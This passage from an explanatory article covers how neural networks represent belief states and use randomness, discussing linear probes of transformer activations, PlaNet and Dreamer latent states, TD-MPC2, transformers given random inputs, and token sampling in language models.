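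Shai and colleagues looked for a linear map from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to these probabilities. The map reproduced the fractal, although the training data contained only tokens, not the hidden states. In another process, different beliefs sometimes gave the same next-token probabilities. The activations still distinguished these beliefs, but the information was spread over several layers. Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues later studied how a single attention layer computes an approximation of these beliefs, which the following layers refine.

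The network that tracks the random three-state machine is itself deterministic, so the same sequence of tokens always produces the same activations and therefore the same belief. Richens and colleagues warn that when researchers train a probe to find a world model, it can be unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe. The probe here is a linear map, which can contribute little of the model itself. But the networks were small and the processes were artificial, with only a few hidden states, so the results don't show how completely a large language model tracks beliefs about the real world.

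### Random latent states

Some agents have random internal states by design. PlaNet, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2019, learns to control simulated robots from camera images. Its latent state has two parts. The first is a list of numbers that the network updates deterministically from the previous latent state and action. The second is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the first part and, when there is a new image, on that image. To plan, PlaNet uses the same model without images to predict what would follow from different sequences of actions.

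Hafner and colleagues compared this design with two simpler ones on six tasks. A version with only the random part did worse, which they thought was because repeated random draws make it hard to remember information over many steps. A version with only the deterministic part failed to learn. They suggested that the tasks look random to an agent that can't see the full starting state, and that the noise might also make plans more robust.

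*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes the latent state of such networks as an approximation to a belief state. The random part fits that description less well, because a single draw is one guess about the world, not a distribution over guesses. It is better suited to generating possible futures, which PlaNet's planner needs. The experiment compares three networks under one training method, and the deterministic version also lost its way of representing uncertainty about what comes next. It therefore doesn't show that an agent must randomize its memory to predict or act well.

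PlaNet's successors, the Dreamer agents, kept both the deterministic and random parts of its latent state. For DreamerV2, Hafner and colleagues replaced the random part's continuous numbers with draws from lists of categories. Results improved on 42 of 55 Atari games, worsened on 8 and tied on 5. Both versions were random, so the test doesn't show whether randomness was necessary. In 2023, Nicklas Hansen and colleagues published TD-MPC2, which has a fully deterministic latent state and outperformed DreamerV3 across 104 control tasks. Those tasks mostly supplied direct measurements of the robot instead of images, which leaves less uncertainty about its state.

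Networks can also learn to use randomness supplied to them. In 2024 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues gave transformers random numbers as an extra input and trained them to recall stored pairs, colour graphs and explore grid worlds, using objectives that emphasized the worst cases. These transformers did better on difficult inputs than deterministic networks.

In the recall task, suppose a network must memorize ten pairs but has room for only five. If it always keeps the first five, an opponent who knows this can ask about the others, and the network will always fail. If it keeps a random five, it succeeds half the time on any question chosen in advance. When questions are chosen uniformly at random, both strategies succeed half the time, so training on average performance would not favor using the random numbers.

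### Tokens and activations

The network in an ordinary language model computes token probabilities deterministically, apart from small rounding differences between runs. A separate step then draws one token at random and adds it to the text, which is the input for the next round. The draw affects all later activations, but only through that token, which anyone can read. In PlaNet, by contrast, the draw is part of the hidden state and may never appear in the output.

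A language model is unifilar because the text so far and the latest token together determine the updated text. It therefore can't use the two-state shortcut to imitate the copier, at least if it outputs only prints and jams. To get the probabilities right, it has to count the pages printed since the last jam, as a perfect predictor would.

The model must still draw tokens at random for its output to look like the copier's. The chance of a jam is always below one half, so a model that always chose the most likely token would never generate a jam, even though a quarter of the real copier's pages jam.
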